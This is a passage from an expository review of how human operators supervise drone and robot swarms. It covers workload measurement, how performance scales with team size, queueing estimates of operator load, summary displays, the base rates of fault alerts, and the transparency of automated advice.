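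Fixing the quickest problem first is a reasonable rule when every robot's time is worth about the same. Suppose one robot has rolled over and needs 120 seconds of attention, while another keeps searching ground the team has already covered and needs 20. Fixing the second robot first delays the overturned one by 20 seconds, while the reverse order delays the second by 120 seconds. The operator should therefore start with the overturned robot only if a second of its time is worth more than six times a second of the other's. The difference would easily be that large for a drone drifting towards a crowd, so the rule should account for danger as well as repair time.

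### Comparing vehicle-based and task-based control

A 2014 experiment compared individual orders with group orders in a simulator called RESCHU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles). With vehicle-based control, one operator assigned tasks to each vehicle. With task-based control, the operator listed tasks and the vehicles divided them among themselves.

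Task-based control gave significantly better overall performance and held up better as workload increased. Even a little previous video-game experience was also linked to better performance. The researchers recommended a flexible system that lets people concentrate on the main goal but still take lower-level control when necessary, without performance getting worse.

Task-based control also leaves much of the operator's work in RESCHU unchanged. *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli, 2015) followed up the experiment with a small pilot study of the task-based version. Vehicles fly towards search locations while hazard areas appear and disappear on the map. The operator chooses a low, medium or high tolerance for damage and asks for a new plan, but can't draw a new route for a vehicle. The software works out new arrival times for all the vehicles,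 and the operator accepts the plan with one click.

When a vehicle reaches its location, the operator opens a picture, reads a description of the target, pans and zooms to find it, and clicks on it. The software then sends the vehicle to its next task. So replanning covers the whole group, but the operator's work searching pictures still grows in proportion to the number of vehicles (O(n)).

Peters and colleagues got complete eye-tracking records from only two of their four participants, a newcomer to the simulator with four vehicles and an expert with eight. About 78% of the newcomer's recorded data and 70% of the expert's came from periods when they were searching a picture. If those shares reflect time spent, each participant searched pictures for seven or eight minutes of the ten-minute mission.

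Neither person looked at the replanning controls often. During searches, 4% of the newcomer's recorded gaze and 1% of the expert's fell on the map, where they would have seen a vehicle flying into a hazard. Two people are far too few to establish typical behaviour, but the map probably got so little attention because a person can't search a picture and watch a map at the same time.

### Swarms that need time to settle

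According to Sycara and Lewis, software that assigns a role to every robot becomes prohibitively slow in very large swarms because of the communication it requires. The alternative is to give each robot simple rules about its neighbours, such as flying in the same direction as they do while keeping a fixed distance. Group behaviour then emerges without any robot having to communicate with the whole swarm, so adding robots doesn't create a bottleneck. However, designers build in the behaviour beforehand, which leaves the operator few ways to change it.

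An operator can command a group of robots through selection or beacons. With selection, the operator draws a rectangle round some robots and gives them a new behaviour. With beacons, the operator places markers on the map that influence any robots nearby. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment with 32 participants in which novices did better with selection than with beacons. An algorithm designed for the task beat the human operators in open spaces. As the spaces became more cluttered, people contributed more, and those using selection outperformed the algorithm.

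Whichever method they use, operators also have to decide when to give the next order. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it has settled. After an order, a swarm's performance may improve for a while before it declines, and a second order given too early can interrupt the improvement. The fan-out formulas instead assume that a robot's performance declines once the operator turns away.

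In their simulation, the operator sent the same compass heading to 40 robots. Each robot had a slightly wrong idea of which way it was facing, so they set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot corrected its heading by averaging it with the headings of neighbours within four metres:

new heading = (own heading + sum of neighbours' headings) / (1 + number of neighbours)

For example, three robots might be in a row, where the middle one can sense both of the others but the outer two can sense only the middle one. The operator orders them north. The first heads 30 degrees too far east, the second goes due north and the third heads 30 degrees too far west. Each robot then repeatedly averages its heading with those of the robots it can sense. The outer robots are 15 degrees off after one round, 7.5 after two and about 4 after three. If all three could sense one another, they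 would agree after one round.

If the operator sees the robots spreading out and sends another heading after two seconds, each robot interprets the new heading with a new error, and the averaging starts again. An operator who keeps doing this may never see the swarm settle, even though it would have settled within seconds if left alone. Even if the operator waits, the robots can agree on a direction that is slightly wrong, for instance when more of the original errors were to the east than to the west.

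The operator could also order the robots to space themselves out. They then moved apart if they were closer than 1.5 metres and together if they were more than 3 metres apart. This kept the swarm together and spread it over more ground. But the robots worked out their neighbours' headings by watching them move, so moving into position made the averaging less accurate. An early order to spread out could therefore leave the swarm heading the wrong way.

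Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide the swarm around a 100-by-100-metre area with 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Each person completed one mission with no communication delay, one with a ten-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

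| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as its members become more closely linked. (It is the second eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which robots are neighbours.) With a delay, people gave fewer commands and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because the delay made people wait for each command to take effect.

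However, people found the most targets when there was no delay, which was also when their swarms were least connected. The missions with the predictive display are more encouraging for the idea, since people gave about a third fewer commands and found almost as many targets. But the delay changed several things at once, including how old the operator's picture of the swarm was. A better test would have some people wait between commands when there was no delay.

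Operators also differed in when and how often they told the robots to space themselves out. Those who gave many such orders covered more ground but had larger heading errors, while the robots of those who gave few agreed on a direction more often. Neither group found more targets than the other, so the best time for a second order probably depends on whether the mission needs wide coverage or accurate steering.

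Waiting is risky if the swarm appears to be settling but actually has a fault. A stop order needs no averaging, so it works as soon as it arrives. But with a ten-second delay each way, the operator sees the problem ten seconds late and the order takes another ten seconds to arrive. In those 20 seconds, the simulated robots, which moved at half a metre per second, would travel 10 metres, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 200 metres.

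### Orders in ordinary language

A language model can translate an operator's words into tactics. The operator might say, "Search the buildings north of the school, but keep off the main street." The model would have to turn this into a type of survey, a list of buildings and an area to avoid, and pass them to the allocation software. The operator no longer has to find each item in a menu, but does have to check that the model's translation is correct.

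Whether speaking an order saves time depends on how often the resulting plan is wrong and how long it takes to check. Suppose an order takes 40 seconds to give with menus, or 10 seconds to speak and 15 to check. If correcting a wrong plan takes another 60 seconds, speech is faster on average only when fewer than one plan in four is wrong. If the check takes 30 seconds, speech is never faster. Skipping the check would save time, but one misunderstood order could then send sixty drones to the wrong street.

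A user study needs to report more than how quickly people gave their orders. It should also include how many plans were wrong, how many of those the operators caught before launch, and how long the checking took.

Operators can use speech together with the map. "North of the school" is ambiguous if a building stands to the north-east, and tapping the building would be faster than describing it. In simulated missions where people could call plays by several input methods, participants wanted to be able to switch methods partway through an order.

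## How workload changes as machines are added

An operator can order eighty drones to search an area as easily as eight, but more drones produce more pictures to check and more faults to fix. Researchers have to measure workload to find out how quickly it grows, and each of the usual methods captures only part of it.

### Four ways to measure workload

Researchers most often measure workload with a questionnaire. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 non-military studies in which one person supervised several robots. Of the 22 that measured workload, 18 used the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People fill it in after a task, rating the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and a high performance rating means the person thinks they did badly.

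The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, operators also pick the scale that contributed more to their workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight. Suppose an operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 70, 60, 30 and 40, in the order above, with weights of 5, 0, 4, 3, 1 and 2. The raw score is 48 and the weighted score is 65, so a raw score from one study is not comparable with a weighted score from another.

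The NASA-TLX gives one score for a whole session, so an operator who has 25 quiet minutes and five frantic ones may give a middling score that describes neither period. Hunt and colleagues also point out that a rating made afterwards can't help a system adapt to the operator's workload as it changes.

People's estimates of their own capacity are only indirect evidence of how many machines they can manage. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with software that advised them what to do next, and 6.83 without it. This shows that they liked the software, but it doesn't establish that they could manage seven drones.

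A second method is to add another task and see how much performance suffers. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which people operated a robot arm with and without something else to monitor. The measure was the percentage change in the time they took, so going from 60 seconds to 75 would be a 25% slowdown. The average slowdown was smaller with a control system that used the operator's gaze than with a joystick, and the raw NASA-TLX score was 18 rather than 33.

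The second task can also disrupt the first. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes a simulation in which operators monitored and redirected missiles in flight while answering instant messages as a second task. Some became so absorbed in the messages that they neglected the missiles.

Researchers can also calculate utilisation, the share of a session that an operator spends on tasks. Computer logs make this easy to measure, but they miss hard thinking done without touching the mouse and count unnecessary route changes as work.

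Body signals have the advantage of being continuous. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) combined the NASA-TLX with blink rate, facial temperature and skin conductance, which sensors on two fingers recorded 128 times a second. But some signals respond slowly. In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025), each level of workload lasted five minutes to give the body time to react. A 30-second emergency could end before the slower signals settled.

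A signal can also have several causes. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) uses heart rate to estimate both mental workload and whole-body physical effort, so a fast pulse alone isn't enough to determine whether an operator is thinking hard or has just run up the stairs. Researchers therefore combine heart rate with other signals, such as pupil size, breathing and posture, as they did with the OFFSET commanders.

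Ratings and body signals can disagree because they cover different periods and respond to different things. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, varied how many robots were active in a swarm of 15. With more active robots, people felt more aroused and found the task harder. They were also more absorbed with several active robots than with one, and time seemed to pass faster. A faster pulse might therefore reflect interest as much as strain. An operator who has given up on half the drones may also become calmer and report less effort while the mission gets worse, so studies of workload need to measure performance too.

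### Experiments with larger and larger teams

Researchers in Pittsburgh tested the effect of team size in a simulation of robots searching a damaged urban area for victims. In Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, performance improved when the number of robots rose from four to eight, then worsened from eight to twelve. Workload increased at each step, and each robot accomplished less as the team grew.

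Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) then split the job into two parts in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*. In one condition, people only directed the robots to explore as much ground as possible. In another, the robots followed fixed paths and people only used the cameras to look for victims. When people did both, performance again peaked at eight robots. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that navigation was the limiting factor, and recommended automating it while people identified the targets.

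With navigation automated, the operator still has to examine the images, which can become the next bottleneck, as in the small RESCHU pilot study. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) gave pairs of operators 24 robots and found that automatic path planning improved performance but may have weakened situation awareness.

Operators can supervise more vehicles when each needs less guidance. In an experiment published in 2007, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves. Their main job was to redirect the missiles to new targets. With 16 missiles, situation awareness and three measures of performance were significantly worse. The decline therefore began somewhere above 12 missiles, compared with above 8 robots in the Pittsburgh searches.

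The best team size also depends on how heavily a study penalises lost robots. In the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings (2007), described further in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, people with two robots collected just under eight objects per session. The number collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off, but teams of six or eight lost more robots than smaller teams. The score was objects collected minus robots lost. If each lost robot counted as ten objects, the same results would favour a smaller team.

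A more recent experiment measured what operators knew as well as what they achieved. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated inspections of five buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop in the next minute. Afterwards, the pilots rated their workload on the ten-point Bedford scale, which is based on how much mental capacity a person has to spare.

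| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |

When the number of drones rose from five to ten, output per drone hardly changed, but the pilots' knowledge of drone status fell by about a quarter. A company that measured only output could double its fleet without noticing that its pilots knew less about which drones were in trouble.

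The drop in output per drone at 15 is harder to interpret. The largest fleets had covered about 90% of the buildings' 532 inspection points, so they may have been running out of work. GPS faults also increased in proportion to the number of drones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more drones from that of more faults. The averages are also rough, because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely.

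The pilots also worked differently as fleets grew. One said that with fewer drones he could plan which buildings to finish first, but with a large fleet his priority was to keep everyone safe. Another considered five drones comfortable and ten challenging, and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

None of these experiments establishes an exact number at which performance collapses. Sycara and Lewis cite human data in which performance per robot falls smoothly as the team grows, even at the fan-out limit. An experiment with teams of four, eight and twelve can only find a peak at one of those sizes. The evidence also comes from teams much smaller than a hundred machines. The largest team in any of the 35 studies that Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed had 20 robots, although their review excluded military research and swarms that shared a common goal.

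### Why four robots can be more work than twenty

The number of vehicles matters mainly because each one can create work for the operator. If every robot needs help at the same average rate, the share of time the operator has to spend helping them is

busy share = N × t/T

where N is the number of robots, t is how long the operator spends on each request, and T is the average time from one request by a robot to its next.

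If four unreliable robots each need 25 seconds of help every two minutes, the operator is busy 83% of the time (4 × 25/120). Twenty reliable robots that each need 30 seconds of help every half hour keep the operator busy only 33% of the time.

| Team | Work for the operator | Busy share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unreliable robots | 25 seconds per robot every 2 minutes | 83% |
| The same 4 robots after repairs | 25 seconds per robot every 12 minutes | 14% |
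| 20 reliable robots | 30 seconds per robot every 30 minutes | 33% |
| The same 20 robots, now sending pictures | As above, plus an 8-second picture from each robot every 5 minutes | 87% |

Repairing the four robots frees most of the operator's time, even though the team stays the same size. Asking the twenty reliable robots for pictures takes up more of the operator's time, even though they are as reliable as before. An experiment that reports only the number of robots leaves out most of what a planner needs to apply its result elsewhere.

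Even this calculation uses averages, which hide the moments when several robots need help at once. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that tracks the demands on the operator from moment to moment. In the simulation, drones were damaged when they crossed hazard areas. The model used the time available and where the operator was looking to predict when the operator would fail to prevent damage. When the researchers used these predictions to warn operators about particular threats, the damage rate fell by half. The number of drones could not have been used to time these warnings, because the danger changed even when the number of drones stayed the same.

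More automation usually lengthens the time between requests but doesn't always improve the result. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski found studies in which automation reduced workload and improved performance, and others in which a higher level of automation brought no improvement. The automation may handle the easy cases and leave the operator with rarer, harder ones that take longer to understand. Both T and t in the formula would then rise.

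### Does keeping operators below 70% busy prevent decline?

A common rule of thumb is that performance declines once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. The figure seems to come from earlier research on air traffic controllers. Cummings and Guerlain concluded from their missile experiment that 70% was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline, and suggested that it might apply to other systems.

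There is a good reason to leave operators some spare time. Suppose problems arrive at random, take 20 seconds to fix on average, and vary in length so that most are short and a few are long. If the operator fixes them in order of arrival, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a problem:

average wait = average repair time × busy share/(1 − busy share)

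| Busy share | Average wait | Problems that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 seconds | 10% |
| 50% | 20 seconds | 24% |
| 70% | 47 seconds | 45% |
| 80% | 80 seconds | 59% |
| 90% | 180 seconds | 77% |

Waits rise steeply when the operator is busy more than 70% of the time, but 70% is not a sharp threshold. The average wait at that level, 47 seconds, might be acceptable in a slow survey where a stopped robot only delays the work. If each problem could cause a crash within 30 seconds, an operator who was busy 70% of the time would start too late on almost half of them. Even an operator who was busy 30% of the time would start too late on one in ten.

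These figures are somewhat pessimistic for a small team, because a robot already waiting for help can't make another request. But they are also optimistic, because real operators tire and don't notice every problem immediately.

The maze experiment is a useful test of the 70% rule. Crandall and Cummings published the average time each robot spent receiving attention, working alone and waiting. Multiplying the attention time by the number of robots, then dividing by the sum of all three times, gives a rough estimate of how busy the operators were.

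| Robots | Operator's estimated busy share | Share of each robot's time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 18% |
| 4 | 84% | 33% |
| 6 | 90% | 43% |
| 8 | 93% | 50% |

People with two robots were already busy more than 70% of the time, but they achieved more with four or six, when they were busy 84% to 90% of the time. So 70% does not appear to be a general limit. One possible reason is that some of the work with two robots was optional. People left each robot alone for an average of only 22 seconds with two robots, compared with 52 seconds with eight, so they may often have stepped in before they needed to. They could have dropped this extra work when they had more robots.

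A high percentage of busy time is a warning sign only if the work is necessary, and mouse-click logs can't show whether it is. The sessions also lasted just eight minutes. People may be able to stay 90% busy for that long without visible harm, but planning a four-hour shift on that basis would be unwise.

When delays do little harm, a reasonable first estimate for planning is that necessary work can fill up to 70% of an operator's time. Where a late response could injure someone, the planner should calculate the limit from the longest acceptable delay, which will often give a much lower figure.

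### Long quiet watches and sudden crises

Very low workload also causes problems, because people find it difficult to stay ready when they have little to do. If a fleet of reliable drones needs two minutes of help an hour, the operator is busy about 3% of the time. If their attention wanders during the rest, they may miss a signal that would have been easy to notice on a busier shift.

In an experiment published in 2013, Cummings and three colleagues had participants supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours while software did most of the scheduling. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time.

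Distraction did not always ruin performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The researchers thought people could manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently between the vehicles and other things. This approach suits work that can wait a few minutes. An operator who checks the screen every five minutes will take two and a half minutes on average to notice a fault that sets off no alarm. That delay may be fine for a drone that has finished its survey early, but not for one drifting towards a road.

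Some laboratory studies of underload are too short to show boredom of this kind. In the experiment behind *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, people moved between underload, normal load and overload while handling four simulated drone-related tasks at once: tracking, monitoring systems, managing resources and listening to communications. This is a sensible way to check whether software can distinguish the three levels, but people may welcome five minutes of light work as a rest, which they would not do in the third hour.

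Even in short sessions, operators can miss problems when automation does most of the work, as they did in the four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell.

A sudden increase in workload after a quiet period can be dangerous. Hunt and colleagues studied abrupt changes in swarm size with 34 people recruited online. Each person watched seven-second clips of red, blue, green and yellow drones crossing the screen. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished, and the person then had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, swarms had between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the second, swarms had between 8 and 24 drones, and the number could change by as much as 16.

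Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy but did affect workload ratings. People generally gave a swarm the same or a higher rating if the previous swarm had been slightly larger, and the same or a lower rating if it had been slightly smaller. Hunt and colleagues suggest that workload lingers after a decrease, while a small increase eases people in. People may also be partly repeating their last answer. Someone who has just rated 20 drones as a 5 may give 18 drones a 5 too, even if none of the earlier strain remains. Since accuracy barely changed, the experiment can't rule this out.

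When the swarm grew or shrank by eight or more drones, the pattern in the workload ratings disappeared, but people were less accurate after an increase than when the swarm stayed the same size, and more accurate after a decrease. Several described large increases as stressful or disorienting. The loss of accuracy is more worrying than the lingering workload ratings, because it did not show up consistently in the ratings people gave after a large change.

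Hunt and colleagues recommend increasing an operator's workload in small steps where possible. An operator who has to take over twenty drones could receive them in groups of four, confirming the state of each group before accepting the next. A controller handing over part of a fleet can arrange this, but the sudden work caused by a gust of wind can't be spread out in the same way. For such emergencies, drones need a safe way to hold position or land by themselves until the operator can attend to them.

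The clips also followed each other quickly, so the participants were already paying attention when the swarm grew. A real operator might face the same increase after three uneventful hours, and would first have to remember what the drones had been doing.

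## How displays and alerts affect what the operator notices

An operator can only correct a fault that the interface makes visible. Suppose one of sixty drones over the town picks up satellite signals that have bounced off a building, and its computed position jumps 40 metres east. The autopilot responds as if the drone had left its planned route and flies it west for eight seconds at 5 metres per second. On the map, the drone's dot jumps east and then slides back into place, but the real drone is now 40 metres west of the route, above a street.

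After those eight seconds the map looks normal, because it shows the position the drone reports. Only separate evidence could expose the fault, such as a camera picture that doesn't match the map, or a neighbouring drone's measurement of the distance between the two drones. Errors can occur at every step from the fault to the operator's response.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| The drone reports its position | The report is wrong but looks plausible |
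| The display combines the drone with healthy ones | The picture of the group barely changes |
| Software checks for faults | It gives no alert, or gives one among many false ones |
| The operator notices | The operator is busy elsewhere, or takes silence to mean that all is well |
| The operator diagnoses the fault | The operator blames the wind, or suspects the wrong drone |
| The operator acts | The order comes too late or doesn't suit the fault |

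Recalling the drone is the obvious order but a poor one, because the drone will fly home with the same error and try to land 40 metres from its launch spot. An operator who had diagnosed the fault correctly might instead steer it home using its camera.

### What a summary of the group hides

Sixty moving dots are hard to follow, so designers often replace them with a summary of the group. Summaries differ in how much of a fault they show. While the drone's reported position is wrong by 40 metres, the operator could see any of the following.

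| What the display shows | What changes on the screen |
|---|---|
| Every drone | One dot in sixty moves 40 metres |
| The group's average position | The marker moves about 0.7 metres |
| The midpoint between the outermost drones | The marker moves 20 metres if the drone was already the easternmost, and may not move at all if it was in the middle |
| The number of drones on each task | Nothing |
| A few selected drones | Nothing, unless the faulty drone is one of them |

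A display that summarizes a swarm needs less data than one that shows every robot, and it can let operators predict the swarm's behavior just as accurately. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested a display with two ellipses, one around the whole swarm and one around its middle half, plus a marker at the midpoint. This display needs 34 numbers per update, compared with 6,144 to show the position and heading of all 2,048 robots in one of his simulated swarms. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, found that people predicted a swarm's future state as accurately from its average position and a bounding ellipse as from a display of every robot. Displays of only a few "leader" robots led to worse predictions.

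A summary can also help people answer questions about several groups at once. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays of four groups of 200 simulated drones. The operator guided the groups as they searched a city for good sites and moved to the best ones. One display drew all 800 drones as coloured dots. The other drew one icon per group, divided into four parts whose brightness showed how many drones were exploring, favouring a site, committed to it or moving there.

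People using the group icons answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 65% for those using the individual dots. But the icon users did not choose significantly better sites, and they rated the mental demand higher. The comparison drew on separate studies at different universities, each with 28 people in the analysis, so the display was not the only difference between the groups.

The questions were about groups and sites, such as which groups were investigating site 3. The summary was well suited to these questions, so the result doesn't show that anyone would have noticed one drone in the wrong place. The icons also weren't solely responsible for the result. People who used them kept many information windows open, and in a follow-up, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), keeping these windows permanently visible was associated with better answers.

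Results for abstract displays vary with the task. Roundtree and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did worse with abstract displays than with displays of individual robots when guiding a swarm to a place or keeping it away from one, but equally well or better when communication bandwidth varied. Less detail may be enough for simple steering. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a large online study in which people used swarms to push objects, recommends very simple feedback about the swarm's state.

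To diagnose a fault, the operator has to find the individual machine. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to single robots for this, even when a heat map or similar summary reduces their workload. Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019), in *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, provide both views in an augmented-reality interface. The user sets a goal for the whole swarm and can then select single robots to replace ones that have failed.

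Another compromise is to highlight only the exceptions. In the tablet interface that 31 people used in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), active robots are dark blue, trapped ones yellow and dead ones light blue. The user frees a trapped robot by swiping near it, and marks dangerous areas in red so that the robots avoid them. Highlighting exceptions works well for faults the system can detect, but the drone above the street would stay dark blue because it is still active and the software registers it as on its route.

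Tests of such interfaces should therefore include some faults that the software doesn't recognise. In a similar search task, *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) combines participants' ratings of their own situation awareness with objective measures, and assesses performance separately by how close the robots get to the target.

### Judging a swarm by eye

People are good at recognising what a swarm as a whole is doing. In one of Walker's experiments, 72 people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 robots that were gathering at a point, flocking in one direction or spreading out. Some of the robots ignored the rest and moved at random. Each time a person recognised a behaviour, the next video of it contained more of these robots. On average, people could still name the behaviour when about 85% of the robots moved at random.

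That figure may somewhat overstate people's ability to recognise the behaviours, since lucky guesses counted as recognition. Even so, it is worrying for anyone who relies on an operator to spot faults by eye, because a swarm can apparently look as if it is doing its job when most of its members aren't. People were also worse at recognising a video with no pattern than at recognising any of the three behaviours.

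Several participants said they had deliberately unfocused their eyes to take in the whole picture. This works well for recognising flocking but poorly for finding one drone that has left its route.

In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), observers judged whether robots with planted faults were affecting a swarm. They were right 55% of the time in the first scenario, 96% in the second and 89% in the third. The paper attributes the first score, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, to the difficulty of judging a swarm at the start of a series of tasks, before it has had to respond to much. Poor early detection matters because an operator has the most time to correct a fault in its early stage.

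Operators can also tell that something is wrong with a swarm more easily than they can tell which robot is responsible. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), 50 online observers answered separate questions about whether a fault had occurred and which robots were behaving wrongly. Measuring only whether operators notice a fault will overstate their ability to intervene.

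An operator who looks away from a swarm has to guess where it will be when they look back. Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, found that people underestimated time when they predicted a swarm's movement, and located the swarm less accurately when it moved in a complex pattern. An operator who judges a swarm by its position may therefore suspect a fault that isn't there or miss a real one.

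### Alerts when faults are rare

Software can check every drone continuously, which no person can do. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts how a robot in a swarm is likely to move, given where the others are, and a second step that classifies the robot as normal or suspect. In tests with faulty and hostile robots, an earlier version of this method flagged more than 90% of them (its sensitivity) and left more than 90% of healthy robots alone (its specificity).

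Figures like these can still mean that nearly all alerts are false. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity makes 1,000 checks, and the drone is faulty in ten of them. It flags nine of the ten faults. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy cases, which is 99 false alarms. Of the 108 alerts, only 8% are real. In general,

share of alerts that are real = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

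where p is the share of checks in which the drone is faulty, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. If only one check in 1,000 involved a faulty drone, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real, although the software would be exactly as good as before.

A designer can make the software require stronger evidence before it gives an alert. The software then gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The designer can also make it wait until the same drone fails two checks in a row. The table below assumes that each alert takes the operator 20 seconds to investigate.

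| Results from 1,000 checks with ten faults | Faults flagged | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Time spent on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% | 36 minutes |
| Stricter: 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 7 | 3 | About 10 | 41% | About 6 minutes |
| Alert only after two failed checks | About 8 | About 2 | About 10 | 45% | 6 minutes |

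If the software checked each of sixty drones once a minute, it would make 1,000 checks in about 17 minutes. The alerts from those checks would take the operator 36 minutes to investigate, so the operator could not keep up.

Waiting for two failed checks comes out best in a calculation that assumes the errors are independent, but a healthy drone hovering beside an unusual building could fail both checks for the same reason. With one check a minute, waiting for the second would also leave the drone above the street for at least another minute before the alert.

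False alarms and missed faults both change how the operator behaves afterwards. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means leaving the machines alone when no alert sounds. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. After several of them, an operator may finish another task before checking the next alert. Missed faults mainly reduce reliance, so the operator goes back to checking the drones directly and has less time for other tasks.

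Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this account by tracking where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. Some had no alerting aid, some had a perfect one, and others had one that was right 60% of the time and erred towards either false alerts or misses. The results fitted the account. In two other simulated drone experiments, false alarms from unreliable aids were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the operator's other tasks. The two effects are not fully separate, since someone who has stopped believing a system's alerts may well doubt its silence too.

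More noticeable alerts can help operators only with faults that the software flags. Roundtree and colleagues cite a simulated reconnaissance mission in which colours, written and spoken messages and vibrations helped operators identify 99.9% of signals, with shorter response times and lower workload.

### Showing the reasons for a recommendation

Transparency means showing the operator what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. For example, a planner that sends a drone to the school might show that it selected this drone because it was the closest one with a suitable camera, and that the drone should arrive in two minutes with 40% of its battery left. The operator can then check the reasoning as well as the choice.

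Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested how much this helps. In each of 120 simulated missions, software recommended one of two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Participants had 60 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. They also had to say whether the software's information was accurate.

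All 193 participants in the study saw the final scores for each vehicle. Those in the high-transparency groups also saw how hazards on the route had changed the scores. For instance, if a storm added 14 minutes to a journey but the software had added only 10, they could compare the two figures. The software was reliable in 65% of missions for half the groups and in 90% for the others.

| Average result | Medium transparency | High transparency |
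|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, with the information judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time to make a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, when the software was 90% reliable | 67% | 65% |

High transparency made people faster, reduced their workload and helped them recognise good advice, but it did not help them catch bad advice. With the more reliable software, people at both levels of transparency accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations.

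The figure for rejections is less certain than the others because each person in the groups with 90% reliable software saw at most a dozen wrong recommendations. Participants also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. Real operators seldom get such prompt feedback and may find it harder to learn when to distrust the advice.

Other studies, however, show that transparency can help people catch errors. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes experiments in which transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections, and some in which it shortened response times. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency again made people faster, and it also reduced their workload and made them better at distinguishing good advice from bad. Telling them whether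 the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make their use of it more accurate. Shorter decision times or better ratings do not show that people are catching more errors.

An explanation can also mislead the operator if the data behind it is wrong. Suppose the planner recommends the drone above the street for the next survey because its recorded position is the closest to the building. If that position is wrong, the explanation will still seem sound. To catch the mistake, the operator would need to see where the position came from and whether data from any other sensor matched it.

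### Why operators stop checking

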